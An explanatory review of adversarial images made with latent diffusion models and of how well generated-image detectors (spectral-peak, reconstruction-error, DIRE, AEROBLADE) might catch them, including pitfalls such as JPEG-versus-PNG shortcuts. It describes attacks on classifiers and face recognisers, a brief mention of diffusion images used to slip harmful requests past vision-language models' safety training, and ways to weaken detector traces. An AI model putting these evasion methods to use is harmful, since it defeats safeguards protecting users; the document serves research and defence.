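# Can deepfake detectors catch adversarial images made with latent diffusion, and how much protection would that give?

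## Adversarial images made with latent diffusion, and the detectors they might meet

An adversarial image is one that someone has made or altered so that a machine-learning model gives an output the attacker wants and the model's users do not. The targeted model, called the victim model, may be a classifier that names the object in a picture, a face recogniser that matches a face to an identity, or a vision-language model that takes pictures and text and replies in text. People usually notice nothing wrong with the picture. Early adversarial images were ordinary photographs with a faint layer of pixel noise. Since 2023 researchers have also made them with latent diffusion models, the type of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. These images can differ from the original in colour, texture and shape and still pass for an ordinary photograph.

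Image generators may leave statistical traces in the images they produce. Separate research has produced detectors that look for such traces, or for signs of a forged face, and many papers call all of them deepfake detectors. Placed in front of a victim model, such a detector might stop an adversarial image merely because the image is synthetic, without any knowledge of the attack. The protection would depend on how reliably the detector finds the traces once an attacker knows about the detector, and on how many harmless images also carry them.

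### Norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks

The older type of attack takes an image x and adds a change δ to its pixels. The attacker looks for a δ that pushes the victim model towards a wrong answer while the size of δ stays within a fixed limit, epsilon:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A norm-bounded attack limits the size of the change it makes to an image, as measured by a mathematical norm. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) uses the two common norms: L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer.

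A norm-bounded attack limits the size of the change to an image as a proxy for invisibility, and an unrestricted attack drops that limit. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says that norm-bounded attacks add small noise, while unrestricted attacks manipulate attributes like colour, rotation or style. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's problem as maximising the victim model's error on the single condition that the image "is natural". No formula defines "natural". In practice, researchers support the claim that their images are natural with automatic image-quality scores and examples that readers can inspect.

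In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues applied three norm-bounded attacks and their own unrestricted attack, DiffAttack, to the same photograph. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the norm-bounded attacks changed no value by more than 0.063, or 16 steps out of 255. DiffAttack changed at least one value by 0.84, most of the way from black to white. Its changes were still harder to see because they followed the content of the picture, whereas the smaller changes looked like grain.

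Defences designed for small noise work poorly against these images. In their 2023 work on content-based attacks, Chen and colleagues tested their images against eleven defences, including networks trained on adversarial examples. The defended models still got 58% of the images wrong on average, compared with 7% of the untouched photographs. A safeguard that checks where an image came from, regardless of its effect on the model under attack, could help fill this gap.

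### Encoder, denoiser, decoder

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced latent diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, so training them was slow and took a lot of computing power. Latent diffusion models work in a smaller space and have three parts.

The encoder compresses an image x into a latent z, a grid of numbers with lower height and width. The reduction factor is f = H/h = W/w, where the image measures H by W and the latent h by w. Rombach and colleagues compared factors from 1 to 32 and got their best results with 4 and 8. Eight became the usual choice for text-to-image models. *Matryoshka Diffusion Models*, a 2023 paper on a rival design, also found that its latent-diffusion baseline generated better images from text with the eightfold encoder. At that factor, a 512 by 512 pixel image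 becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and each cell represents a block of 64 pixels.

The denoiser works only on latents. During training, the developers mix a clean latent z₀ with random Gaussian noise n:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

Here t is the step number, and ᾱₜ is a preset value that falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows. When ᾱₜ is 0.64, for instance, the mixture is 0.8 times the clean latent plus 0.6 times the noise. At the last of Stable Diffusion's 1,000 steps, the clean latent has a weight of about 0.07, so hardly any of the picture remains. The denoiser receives zₜ and t and learns to predict the noise n. Its training loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually guided by a text prompt, until it reaches a clean latent.

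The decoder turns that latent into pixels in a single pass. Rombach and colleagues trained it together with the encoder, before training the denoiser, to produce reconstructions that look realistic and closely match the original. The encoder discards fine detail that people barely perceive, and the decoder has to generate detail to replace it. Every pixel of the finished picture comes from the decoder, whatever the prompt or starting point, so detectors may be able to find a decoder trace, a statistical regularity that decoding leaves in the pixels.

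### From generator to attack

Researchers first made unrestricted adversarial images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), then moved to diffusion models because these produce better images, as *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) recounts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, summarise the scheme that the best-known diffusion attacks share. The attacker maps a photograph to its latent and runs the denoising steps in reverse to get a noisier latent, from which the model can closely reconstruct the photograph. The attacker then shifts this latent in a direction that raises the victim model's loss, a measure of how far its answer is from the correct one. Denoising and decoding turn the shifted latent back into an image. Because the denoiser has learned what natural images look like, the shift tends to appear as plausible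 texture and colour, with little visible noise.

Attackers often cannot see inside the victim model. They then compute the loss on a surrogate, a model they have access to, and rely on transfer, which means that an image that fools one model will often fool others.

DiffAttack edits a real photograph in this way. Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs. With the classifier ResNet-50 as surrogate, it cut the average accuracy of ten other classifiers from about 89% to 39%. The same attack with Inception-v3 as surrogate left the other models at 65%, so the choice of surrogate matters a good deal. Stable Diffusion links words in a prompt to regions of a picture, and DiffAttack also disturbs that link for the labelled object, on the reasoning that a change that disrupts the generator will also disrupt classifiers the attack was not built on.

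Adversarial Content Attack, the method from the 2023 paper on content-based attacks, also edits photographs through Stable Diffusion. As a control, Chen and colleagues passed the same photographs through the model without any attack. This barely affected the ten classifiers tested, which erred on average on 6.8% of the original photographs and 7.4% of the copies. With the attack switched on, the average error on models other than the surrogate rose to between 54% and 59%. The control matters for detection because the harmless copies had been through the same decoder as the adversarial images.

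*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) makes adversarial images from random noise and a class such as "mushroom", without a source photograph. At each denoising step, it adjusts the image to push the classifier under attack towards a wrong answer, aiming for a picture that people would still call a mushroom. With access to the classifier's gradients, the attack succeeded against ResNet-50 in 99.8% of cases. The rate fell to 41.6% when the images were first cleaned with DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to each input and removes it again with a diffusion model. Because no original exists, a defender has nothing to compare the image with, and an attacker can make as many such images as the generator can produce.

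*Adv-Diffusion*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, presents a method for altering a portrait so that a face recogniser identifies the person as someone else, chosen by the attacker. People recognise each other mainly by the eyes, nose and mouth, so the method keeps those regions close to the original and makes most of the changes in the hair, ornaments and background. The team tested the attack on four recognisers, each time building the images with the other three. Depending on the recogniser, 37% to 84% of the altered portraits from the CelebA-HQ collection passed for the target, compared with 1% to 15% of the unaltered ones.

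The field has grown well beyond these four. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogue eighteen papers on diffusion attacks against classifiers, face recognisers and object detectors, and another ten on vision-language models. In most of the vision-language papers, the diffusion model only draws a scene or character that helps a harmful request get past the target model's safety training, and the attacker never alters the latent. Other attacks, such as TRAP, target agents that act on what they see. TRAP influences an agent's choice between images. Wang and colleagues spread the change over many denoising steps, whereas DiffAttack alters a single latent, and they report that 10% to 20% more of their images transfer. *IDATA* (2026) and *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) followed in August and November.

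### Generated, forged or adversarial

The term "deepfake detector" covers tools with different purposes. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) uses it for detectors of GAN and diffusion images in general, whether or not the images show a face. *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) groups face-swap detectors with diffusion detectors. The distinctions matter for stopping adversarial images because each kind of detector responds to a different property of the image.

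Developers train face-forgery detectors on faces that have been swapped into another picture, re-enacted with another person's expressions, or synthesised entirely. One well-known method, Face X-ray, looks for irregularities along the boundary where a pasted face blends into its surroundings. A DiffAttack picture of a pineapple contains no face for a face-forgery detector to examine. Adv-Diffusion images do show a face, but the decoder renders the whole portrait at once, so there is no obvious reason to expect a pasted edge.

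Generated-image detectors judge whether a generator produced all or part of an image, whatever its subject. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) divides them into research tools and commercial services. Among the research tools, DIRE runs an image through a diffusion model and measures how well the model reconstructs it, while DE-FAKE uses numerical summaries of the image and, optionally, its caption. Commercial services such as Hive return a verdict over the web and keep their methods private. Another research tool, AEROBLADE, needs no training and targets latent diffusion specifically, by measuring the error that the encoder and decoder make when they reconstruct an image. Attackers can also target the detectors, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that training-free detectors of AEROBLADE's type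 are inherently vulnerable to such attacks.

Adversarial-input detectors check whether an image is an attack, regardless of its origin. Feature squeezing, from 2017, runs the victim model on both the image and a simplified copy, with fewer colour levels for example, and flags the image if the two outputs differ too much. The detector has to take the victim model into account because an image is adversarial only in relation to some model. AdvDiff images fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but the same images fooled ViT-B, a classifier with a different architecture, only 18% of the time.

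Origin and purpose vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Harmless | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographic** | An unedited holiday photograph | A photograph with norm-bounded noise on top |
| **Generated** | An illustration for a school newsletter, drawn from a text prompt | An AdvDiff mushroom that the classifier labels as something else |

The generated row includes any picture whose pixels came out of a generator, even if it shows a real scene. DiffAttack's edited photographs therefore go in the adversarial column of that row, and laundered images go in the harmless column. Laundered images are real photographs that have passed through the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model with almost no visible change. The unattacked copies in the Adversarial Content Attack experiment are very similar to laundered images.

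The type of attack does not determine the row either. Dai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard norm-bounded attack, on harmless images generated by a latent diffusion model. It succeeded against ResNet-50 in 95% of cases, and the results were generated images with a small, bounded change. Conversely, an attack that uses a diffusion model can end in a photograph. Alotaibi and Ahmed list several attacks in which a diffusion model designs a patch, sometimes for a T-shirt, that hides the wearer from an object detector. Once someone prints the pattern and walks past a camera, the detector receives a photograph rather than an image from a decoder.

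A defender wants to tell adversarial images from harmless ones (the columns of the table), but a generated-image detector only tells generated images from other images (the rows). Even a flawless detector would block the newsletter illustration along with the mushroom, and would let the noisy photograph through. It is useful as a filter against attacks only where generated images are rare among the harmless traffic, or where the operator is willing to reject all generated images.

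### The measures

Most detectors return a score, with higher values for images that look more generated. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a random generated image above a random real one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the detector flags at the threshold its operator has set. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that get the result the attacker wants from the victim model.

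Suppose that a detector scores nine images:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five harmless photographs | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Two harmless generated illustrations | 0.90, 0.60 |
| Two generated adversarial images | 0.80, 0.30 |

Pairing each of the four generated images with each of the five photographs gives twenty pairs. The generated image has the higher score in seventeen of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. If the operator blocks every image that scores above 0.5, the detector flags one photograph and both illustrations. These are three of the seven harmless images, so the false positive rate is 43%. If the test had used only photographs as harmless images, the rate would have been 20%. If both adversarial images fool the victim, the filter lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 50%, since the image that scored 0.30 still gets through.

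The AUROC does not show where to set the threshold, and it does not account for whether a generated image is harmful. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022), for example, tested three detectors on 20,000 images, half real and half generated. Such a test measures how well a detector separates the rows of the earlier table.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare because researchers count success differently. For Adversarial Content Attack, Chen and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those the victim would have got wrong anyway, so the rate would be about 7% even without an attack. The DiffAttack results give the accuracy after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For Adv-Diffusion, Liu and colleagues count a success when the recogniser's similarity score passes a threshold at which it wrongly accepts 1% of pairs of different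 people. The 84% for a face recogniser and the 59% for a set of classifiers therefore do not show that the face attack is stronger.

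## Signal analysis: why generated images carry statistical traces

A detector working from the image alone needs a property that distinguishes generated images from photographs. Researchers usually look for one in the Fourier spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of regular waves and gives the strength of each. Low frequencies, or long waves, make up broad areas of light and shade, while high frequencies, or short waves, make up edges, texture and grain. Most of the known traces lie in the high frequencies, where people rarely notice errors.

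### Upsampling repeats the spectrum

A decoder typically turns 64 by 64 latent cells into 512 by 512 pixels by doubling the width and height three times, with other processing in between. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) showed in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* that the two most common ways of doubling in GANs, transposed convolution and nearest-neighbour interpolation, both insert a zero after every value, then slide a small filter over the result to fill the gaps.

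A row of four values is enough to see what the zeros do:

| | Values | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 5, 2, 1, 2 | 10, 4, 2, 4 |
| With zeros inserted | 5, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0 | 10, 4, 2, 4, 10, 4, 2, 4 |

The new spectrum is the old one written twice. The proof by Zhang and colleagues takes two lines. The spectrum of a row x with N values is

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

In the stretched row, the value x(n) is at position 2n out of 2N. Since 2n/2N equals n/N, each term of the sum stays the same and the first N entries of the spectrum do not change. The next N entries repeat them, because increasing k by N does not change the wave's values at whole-number positions.

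The first entry, 10, is the sum of the row and represents its overall brightness. Its copy is at position 4, which represents the fastest wave that eight values can hold, one that alternates up and down with every value. The filter has to remove this copy. Nearest-neighbour interpolation uses a fixed filter that repeats each value, giving 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2. The entry at position 4 falls to zero, although weakened copies of the other waves remain. In a transposed convolution, the network learns the filter weights, and nothing forces them to cancel the copy. With weights of 1 and 0.8, the row becomes 5, 4, 2, 1.6, 1, 0.8, 2, 1.6, and the entry at position 4 is 10 − 8 = 2. Every second value is slightly too dark, which appears in the spectrum as an isolated peak.

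An eightfold decoder repeats this doubling three times. Each position in the spectrum is called a bin, numbered by how many full waves fit across the row. If a row of a latent has 64 values and its brightness is in bin 0, the first doubling puts a copy in bin 64 of 128. The second gives entries in bins 0, 64, 128 and 192 of 256. After the third, the 512-pixel row can have a peak every 64 bins. A wave that fits 64 times into 512 pixels is 8 pixels long, the width of the block that one latent cell covers. If the decoder draws the first pixel of each block slightly differently from the fifth, that difference repeats across the whole picture. In two dimensions, the peaks form a regular grid.

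Research in 2026 tested this account on synthetic audio, whose generators use the same layers in one dimension. According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026), a single layer that lengthens a signal k times produces ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 evenly spaced peaks, at positions that depend only on the network's architecture. For k = 8 that gives five peaks, which correspond to bins 0, 64, 128, 192 and 256 of the 512-pixel row; the other three are mirror images. In *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, Liu and Liu (2026) calculated from the structure of the speech generator CosyVoice2 that its output could contain tones at 6,000 and 10,000 Hz, and found narrow peaks near both frequencies in 200 recordings. A peak's strength is harder to predict because it depends on the learned filters and on later processing.

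Designers can also weaken the peaks. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank and colleagues trained StyleGAN, a GAN, with three upsampling methods and found that those with larger smoothing filters produced weaker artifacts. Chandrasegaran and colleagues focused on the last upsampling step in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021). According to *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), they found that a small change to a GAN's upsampling layer removed the spectral artifacts, and detectors that depended on them lost their accuracy. So although the peaks are common in generated images, a developer can probably avoid them.

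### The wrong amount of fine detail

A generated image may also have too much or too little power across a range of high frequencies. Upsampling is one cause. In *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020), Durall and colleagues shrank pictures to half their size and restored them with a very simple autoencoder. Both common upsampling methods heavily distorted the spectrum.

The training of diffusion models may be another. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, Jonas Ricker and three co-authors compared the average spectrum of 10,000 generated bedroom pictures per model with that of bedroom photographs. All five diffusion models tended to have too little power at the top of the frequency range. The team then followed one of them, ADM, through its 1,000 denoising steps and computed at each step the relative error

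S_err = S_fake / S_real − 1

where S is the power at a given frequency. Zero is a perfect match, and −0.5 means half the power of a photograph. The match was best about ten steps before the end, when the pictures still contained visible noise. In the remaining steps the model removed more high-frequency power than it should have.

Ricker's team suspects that the shortfall in fine detail comes from the training loss, which usually counts every denoising step equally. A stricter objective, the variational lower bound, would give far more weight to the last steps, which determine fine detail, but it makes training difficult. The last steps are also the hardest, because by then the noise the model has to predict is a tiny part of its input. Two observations fit this explanation. ADM, which adds a small amount of the stricter objective to its loss, reproduces fine detail better than the original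 diffusion model, DDPM, though still not accurately. Generating a picture in more steps also reduces the shortfall. The team presents the link as a hypothesis and did not test it by retraining a model with a different loss.

In a latent diffusion model, the denoiser works on latents, not pixels, so an error of this kind would have to pass through the decoder to reach the image. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the decoder itself matters more. *SPAE* (2026) compares latents encoded from real images with latents generated by a diffusion model. With the classic type of autoencoder, the two spectra differed only slightly, at high frequencies. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) reports that photographs lost about 0.2 dex (37%) of their high-frequency power when they were passed through the autoencoder of PixArt, a latent diffusion model, without any denoising.

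The mismatch can go in either direction. The latent diffusion model in Ricker's study had excess power at high frequencies, like most of the GANs, whereas PixArt's autoencoder removes power. A detector that has learned one decoder's error may therefore be wrong about another's. Representation autoencoders, a newer design, take their latents from a pretrained vision model. In the *SPAE* comparison, the generated latents lacked power from the middle frequencies upwards, so the denoiser does contribute to the mismatch in that case. Pixel diffusion models, which researchers are studying again, have no decoder and so cannot leave a decoder trace.

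### The missing sensor pattern

The light-sensitive elements of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, so all pictures from one camera share a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels. Forensic analysts call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) and use it to match photographs to cameras. A picture generated from a text prompt never passed through a sensor, so it should not carry such a pattern. An attack like DiffAttack starts from a photograph, but the encoder discards much of the fine detail that contains the pattern. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) describes a pass through an autoencoder as a way to erase a photograph's original traces.

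However, a missing camera pattern is weak evidence that an image was generated. To look for a particular camera's pattern, an analyst needs reference pictures from that camera, and the operator of a filter seldom knows which camera took an upload. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) also warn in *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models* that resizing and compression on social networks easily remove forensic traces. Their study does not use the camera pattern, but it applies the method for extracting that pattern to generated images.

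### What the 2022 measurements found

The method starts by removing the content of the picture. Corvi and colleagues pass each image Xᵢ through a denoising filter f, which keeps the scene, and subtract the result to get the noise residual:

Rᵢ = Xᵢ − f(Xᵢ)

They assume that the residual consists of a fingerprint F, the same in all images from one generator, and random noise Wᵢ. Averaging many residuals gives an estimate of the fingerprint:

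F̂ = (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ

With N = 1,000, as in their study, the random part shrinks by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and the fingerprint remains. A Fourier transform of F̂ then reveals any peaks. Ricker's team instead subtracted a smoothed copy from each picture and transformed each residual before averaging the 10,000 spectra. They did the same with photographs for comparison. Both methods pool many images, so a sharp peak in the average may still be hard to find in a single picture.

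Corvi and colleagues found strong peaks for every GAN they tested and for three diffusion models, GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. The peaks were much weaker for ADM and DALL·E 2. Ricker's team found almost no grid in bedroom images from four diffusion models that work directly on pixels. Images from the latent diffusion model had a clear grid, though it was fainter than in GAN images. Both teams therefore found that latent diffusion leaves a grid, but a grid does not prove that an image came from latent diffusion, because GLIDE also works directly on pixels and still produced strong peaks.

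The peaks went together with how well detectors did. Corvi and colleagues took the best of four detectors and trained it once on GAN images and once on images from Latent Diffusion. They tested both versions on resized and compressed pictures:

| Test images | AUROC, trained on GAN images | AUROC, trained on Latent Diffusion | Accuracy, trained on Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion | 0.894 | 0.999 | 97.1% |
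| Stable Diffusion | 0.937 | 1.000 | 99.7% |
| ADM | 0.772 | 0.819 | 52.9% |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.644 | 0.742 | 50.4% |

Training on Latent Diffusion images also helped the detector recognize images from Stable Diffusion, which has a similar decoder, but helped little with the two generators that have weak peaks. The last column also shows that AUROC can be misleading. The detector fairly often gave ADM images higher scores than photographs, yet its accuracy at the preset threshold was barely better than chance. This threshold problem can be partly fixed. When the team combined both versions of the detector and adjusted the output using two real and two synthetic images per generator, average accuracy across all twelve generators rose from 64.5% to 87.8%.

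Ricker's team first tested detectors that other researchers had trained, mostly on GAN images. The best one had an average AUROC of 0.914 on images from diffusion models, but at a false positive rate of 1% it detected only 25.7% of them, compared with 99.7% of GAN images. The team then retrained one of the detectors from scratch for each generator, using 39,000 generated and 39,000 real images of bedrooms. Each retrained version was nearly perfect on images from the generator it was trained on. The version trained on ADM alone also detected more than 90% of the images from each of the other diffusion models at the same 1% false positive rate.

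A detector trained on all the GANs found 26% of diffusion images, while one trained on all the diffusion models found 94% of GAN images. Ricker and his co-authors think that GAN images have conspicuous artifacts, which a detector learns instead of the subtler ones that both families share. Diffusion images lack the conspicuous artifacts, so a detector trained on them has to learn the shared ones. All the retraining used bedroom images of 256 by 256 pixels, which vary far less than the images a deployed filter would receive.

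### Peaks in newer generators

These findings concern generators from 2022. In 2025, Mandelli and colleagues repeated the spectral analysis with images from commercial and open generators, most of them around 1,024 pixels on a side. They show detailed spectra for Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, and all three still had peaks, each in a distinct arrangement. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux 1.1 Pro had a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, although a decoder that upsamples eightfold should produce one that repeats every 8.

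The denoiser, the part of the model that works on latents, may account for the extra factor of two. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) confirms that Flux's autoencoder reduces width and height eightfold. *OP4KSR* (2026) reports a visible grid with a period of 32 pixels in a Flux-based model for enlarging pictures. That model has a sixteenfold autoencoder, and its denoiser handles latent cells in groups of 2 by 2, so each group covers 32 by 32 pixels. The latents showed no grid before the denoiser and a clear one after it. The same grouping with an eightfold autoencoder would give the 16 pixels that Mandelli and colleagues observed, although nobody appears to have tested this for Flux 1.1 Pro itself. If this explanation is right, some of the grid in current images comes from the denoiser, and "decoder trace" is too narrow a name.

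Mandelli and colleagues then tested whether detectors use the peaks. They built a simple detector that filters out the smooth content of an image and averages the strength of the spectrum at the grid points. Its only training was to set a threshold so that it flagged 5% of a separate set of photographs. With an 8-pixel grid, it caught every image from Flux 1.1 Pro, Leonardo AI and Midjourney, but only 54% from SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, and 30% from Starry AI.

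They also erased the peaks, by setting the spectrum to zero at and around each grid point, and ran five neural detectors on the altered images. Only the detector from Corvi and colleagues clearly depended on the peaks. Its detection rate fell by about half on average, and by over 90% for images from Flux.1. The rates of three others fell by less than a tenth on average, so those detectors rely mostly on something else.

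File compression is a likely reason. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a grid in the spectrum at the same frequencies as an eightfold decoder. Developers use compressed images to make most detectors robust, and this may train them to ignore such grids. Because JPEG leaves these traces too, a filter that relies only on peaks would work well on uncompressed files but badly on ordinary web images. Mandelli and colleagues had planned to include Synthbuster, a published detector that uses the peaks, but dropped it because it raised too many false alarms on original photographs.

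### Reconstruction error

A second type of detector uses a generator as its measuring instrument. A model can usually reproduce its own output more closely than it can reproduce a photograph. The decoder can only produce a limited range of pictures. One of its own outputs already lies within that range, whereas a photograph lies somewhat outside it and has to change to fit. If x̃ is the reconstruction of an image x, and d is a measure of the difference between two images, the reconstruction error is

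Δ(x) = d(x, x̃)

The detector flags the image as generated if Δ(x) falls below a threshold τ. DIRE and AEROBLADE, the two best-known methods of this type, differ in how they reconstruct the image and how they use the error.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, use the full diffusion process. They run the denoising steps in reverse, which turns the image into noise, then denoise it again. With I for the inversion and R for the reconstruction, the result is

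DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

The difference is recorded at every pixel, giving a picture rather than a single number. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the difference pictures of real and generated images, and used it instead of a simple threshold to make the decision. The diffusion model was ADM, run for 20 steps in each direction. After training on bedroom images from ADM, the classifier averaged 99.9% accuracy on eight diffusion models, seven of which it had never seen, while existing detectors stayed below 60%. The team also reported no loss under strong JPEG compression or blurring.

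Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, leave out the denoiser. They pass the image once through the encoder E and decoder D of a latent diffusion model. Because the defender does not know which model an attacker used, they try several autoencoders and keep the smallest error:

Δ_min(x) = minᵢ d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x)))

Ricker and colleagues measure d with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activity they produce in an image classifier and agrees better with human judgement than pixel differences do. AEROBLADE applies the threshold directly to d, without a separate classifier. They tested it with three autoencoders on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators, including three versions of Midjourney. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of each generator's images.

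Detection depends greatly on the choice of autoencoder. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, its own autoencoder gave an average precision of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. The autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.722, and the one from Kandinsky 2.1, another generator, scored 0.552. Midjourney does not publish its autoencoder, but the one from Stable Diffusion 2 scored at least 0.997 on images from all three Midjourney versions tested, which suggests that the two autoencoders are closely related.

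Ricker and colleagues also tried adding denoising steps to the reconstruction, which makes AEROBLADE more like DIRE. One or two steps made almost no difference, and more steps reduced accuracy. So for latent diffusion, most of the usable signal comes from the autoencoder.

The reconstruction error also depends on the image's content. An autoencoder reproduces a clear sky or a white wall well whether the picture is real or generated, so the method works best on detailed images and has trouble with simple ones such as logos. Demchenko and colleagues explain in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* how later detectors try to correct for this. HFI subtracts the error for a blurred copy of the image, so that smooth areas cancel out. RDD also compares the error with that of a rotated copy, because rotation makes a generated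 image harder to reconstruct but makes little difference to a photograph.

The threshold is still hard to set. Demchenko and colleagues note that the scores of real and generated images often overlap and that both shift between datasets, so an operator cannot simply adopt a published threshold. The autoencoders of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also generally produce lower errors than older ones. A better autoencoder probably reproduces photographs more faithfully too, which would narrow the gap in error between real and generated images that the method relies on. In Demchenko and colleagues' tests, using the smallest error from several autoencoders sometimes worked less well than using the error from the best single one.

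### Accuracy that came from the file format

Some of the highest detection scores in this field had little to do with traces of generation. While testing AEROBLADE, Ricker and colleagues ran DIRE with its published code and models and got results close to chance. They traced the discrepancy to file formats. The DIRE team had stored the difference pictures of real images as JPEG files, because the original photographs were JPEGs, and those of generated images as PNG files, which lose no information. When Ricker and colleagues converted the generated ones to JPEG at the same quality and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 50%. The classifier had learned to recognise JPEG compression, so it now labelled almost everything as real.

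Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found the same imbalance in six common datasets, including the one for DIRE. They studied GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs, stored as JPEG files of many sizes, with pictures from eight generators, stored as PNG files in four fixed sizes. A standard detector, ResNet-50, became much worse at finding the generated pictures once the team compressed them. This result alone is weak evidence that the detector relied on file format, because compression might also destroy genuine traces.

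The team therefore tested the detector on uncompressed portrait photographs, which have no traces of generation for compression to destroy. It classified 80% of them as real, rising to 95% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression, so it was using compression as a sign of authenticity. Image size also affected accuracy. A detector trained on BigGAN pictures, which measure 128 by 128 pixels, worked well on most photographs but made mistakes on those of about that size.

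When Grommelt and colleagues retrained the detector on real and generated images with matching compression and size, its average accuracy across all generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the matching left less than a quarter of the training images. The earlier mismatch in compression and size had inflated the detector's results on familiar test sets and reduced its accuracy on unfamiliar generators.

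A training-free method cannot learn such a shortcut, but one can still distort its test results. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve detection with a version of reconstruction error on GenImage. The photographs had already been JPEG-compressed and lost less from a second compression than the generated images lost from their first. Once the formats were equalised, reconstruction error with the stronger of two distance measures had an AUROC of 0.98 for GLIDE, 0.93 for BigGAN, 0.84 for Midjourney and 0.79 for ADM. These figures are respectable but well below the near-perfect ones in the original papers. GLIDE and BigGAN score highest even though neither uses a latent diffusion decoder, so low reconstruction error evidently reflects more than a match between image and autoencoder.

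*RA-Det* (2026) attributes DIRE's high scores largely to image format and size. DIRE's underlying idea has held up better than those scores. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) presents a related detector, which remained accurate on PNG files and at two levels of JPEG compression when its developers trained it only on PNG files as a check. The same problem can affect tests on adversarial images. If the attack saves its output as PNG and the harmless photographs are JPEG, a high detection rate may only show that the detector can distinguish the two formats.

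### What changes when the image is adversarial

Suppose the decoder D produces the picture D(z) for a harmless edit, and an attacker shifts the latent by δ to get D(z + δ). The content changes, perhaps enough to fool the victim model. The decoder's layers and learned filters stay the same, so any spectral peaks should appear at the same frequencies, and fine detail should be distorted in much the same way. If the source was a photograph, the encoder has damaged its sensor pattern in both cases. A detector of decoder traces should therefore respond to images from DiffAttack or Adversarial Content Attack even if it wasn't trained on either attack, but it should respond just as strongly to the harmless edit.

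An attacker who works only on the latent would also find it hard to remove the traces. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, changes to PixArt's latent affected the picture's high frequencies 3.5 to 11 times less than equally large changes made directly to pixels. The attacker therefore has good control over the content but little control over the fine detail, where most of the traces lie. However, the attacker could still change the pixels after decoding.

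The prediction is less certain for detectors that use reconstruction error. AEROBLADE gives a low error if the encoder can recover a latent that decodes to nearly the same picture. An attack may push the latent towards values that were rare in the autoencoder's training, which could make the reconstruction poor. DIRE is more vulnerable because it also relies on the denoiser, and attacks work by steering the image away from what the denoiser would have produced on its own.

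Some attacks would leave weaker traces from the start. An attacker can use a pixel diffusion model, which has no decoder, or keep the generated pixels only where the attack needs them. When a latent diffusion model fills in part of a photograph, the whole picture passes through the autoencoder and comes out with a grid-like spectrum. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that restoring the original pixels outside the filled area brought the spectrum closer to that of real images. The difference shrank by about nine tenths for varied scenes from OpenImages, but only by a sixth for CelebA-HQ portraits.

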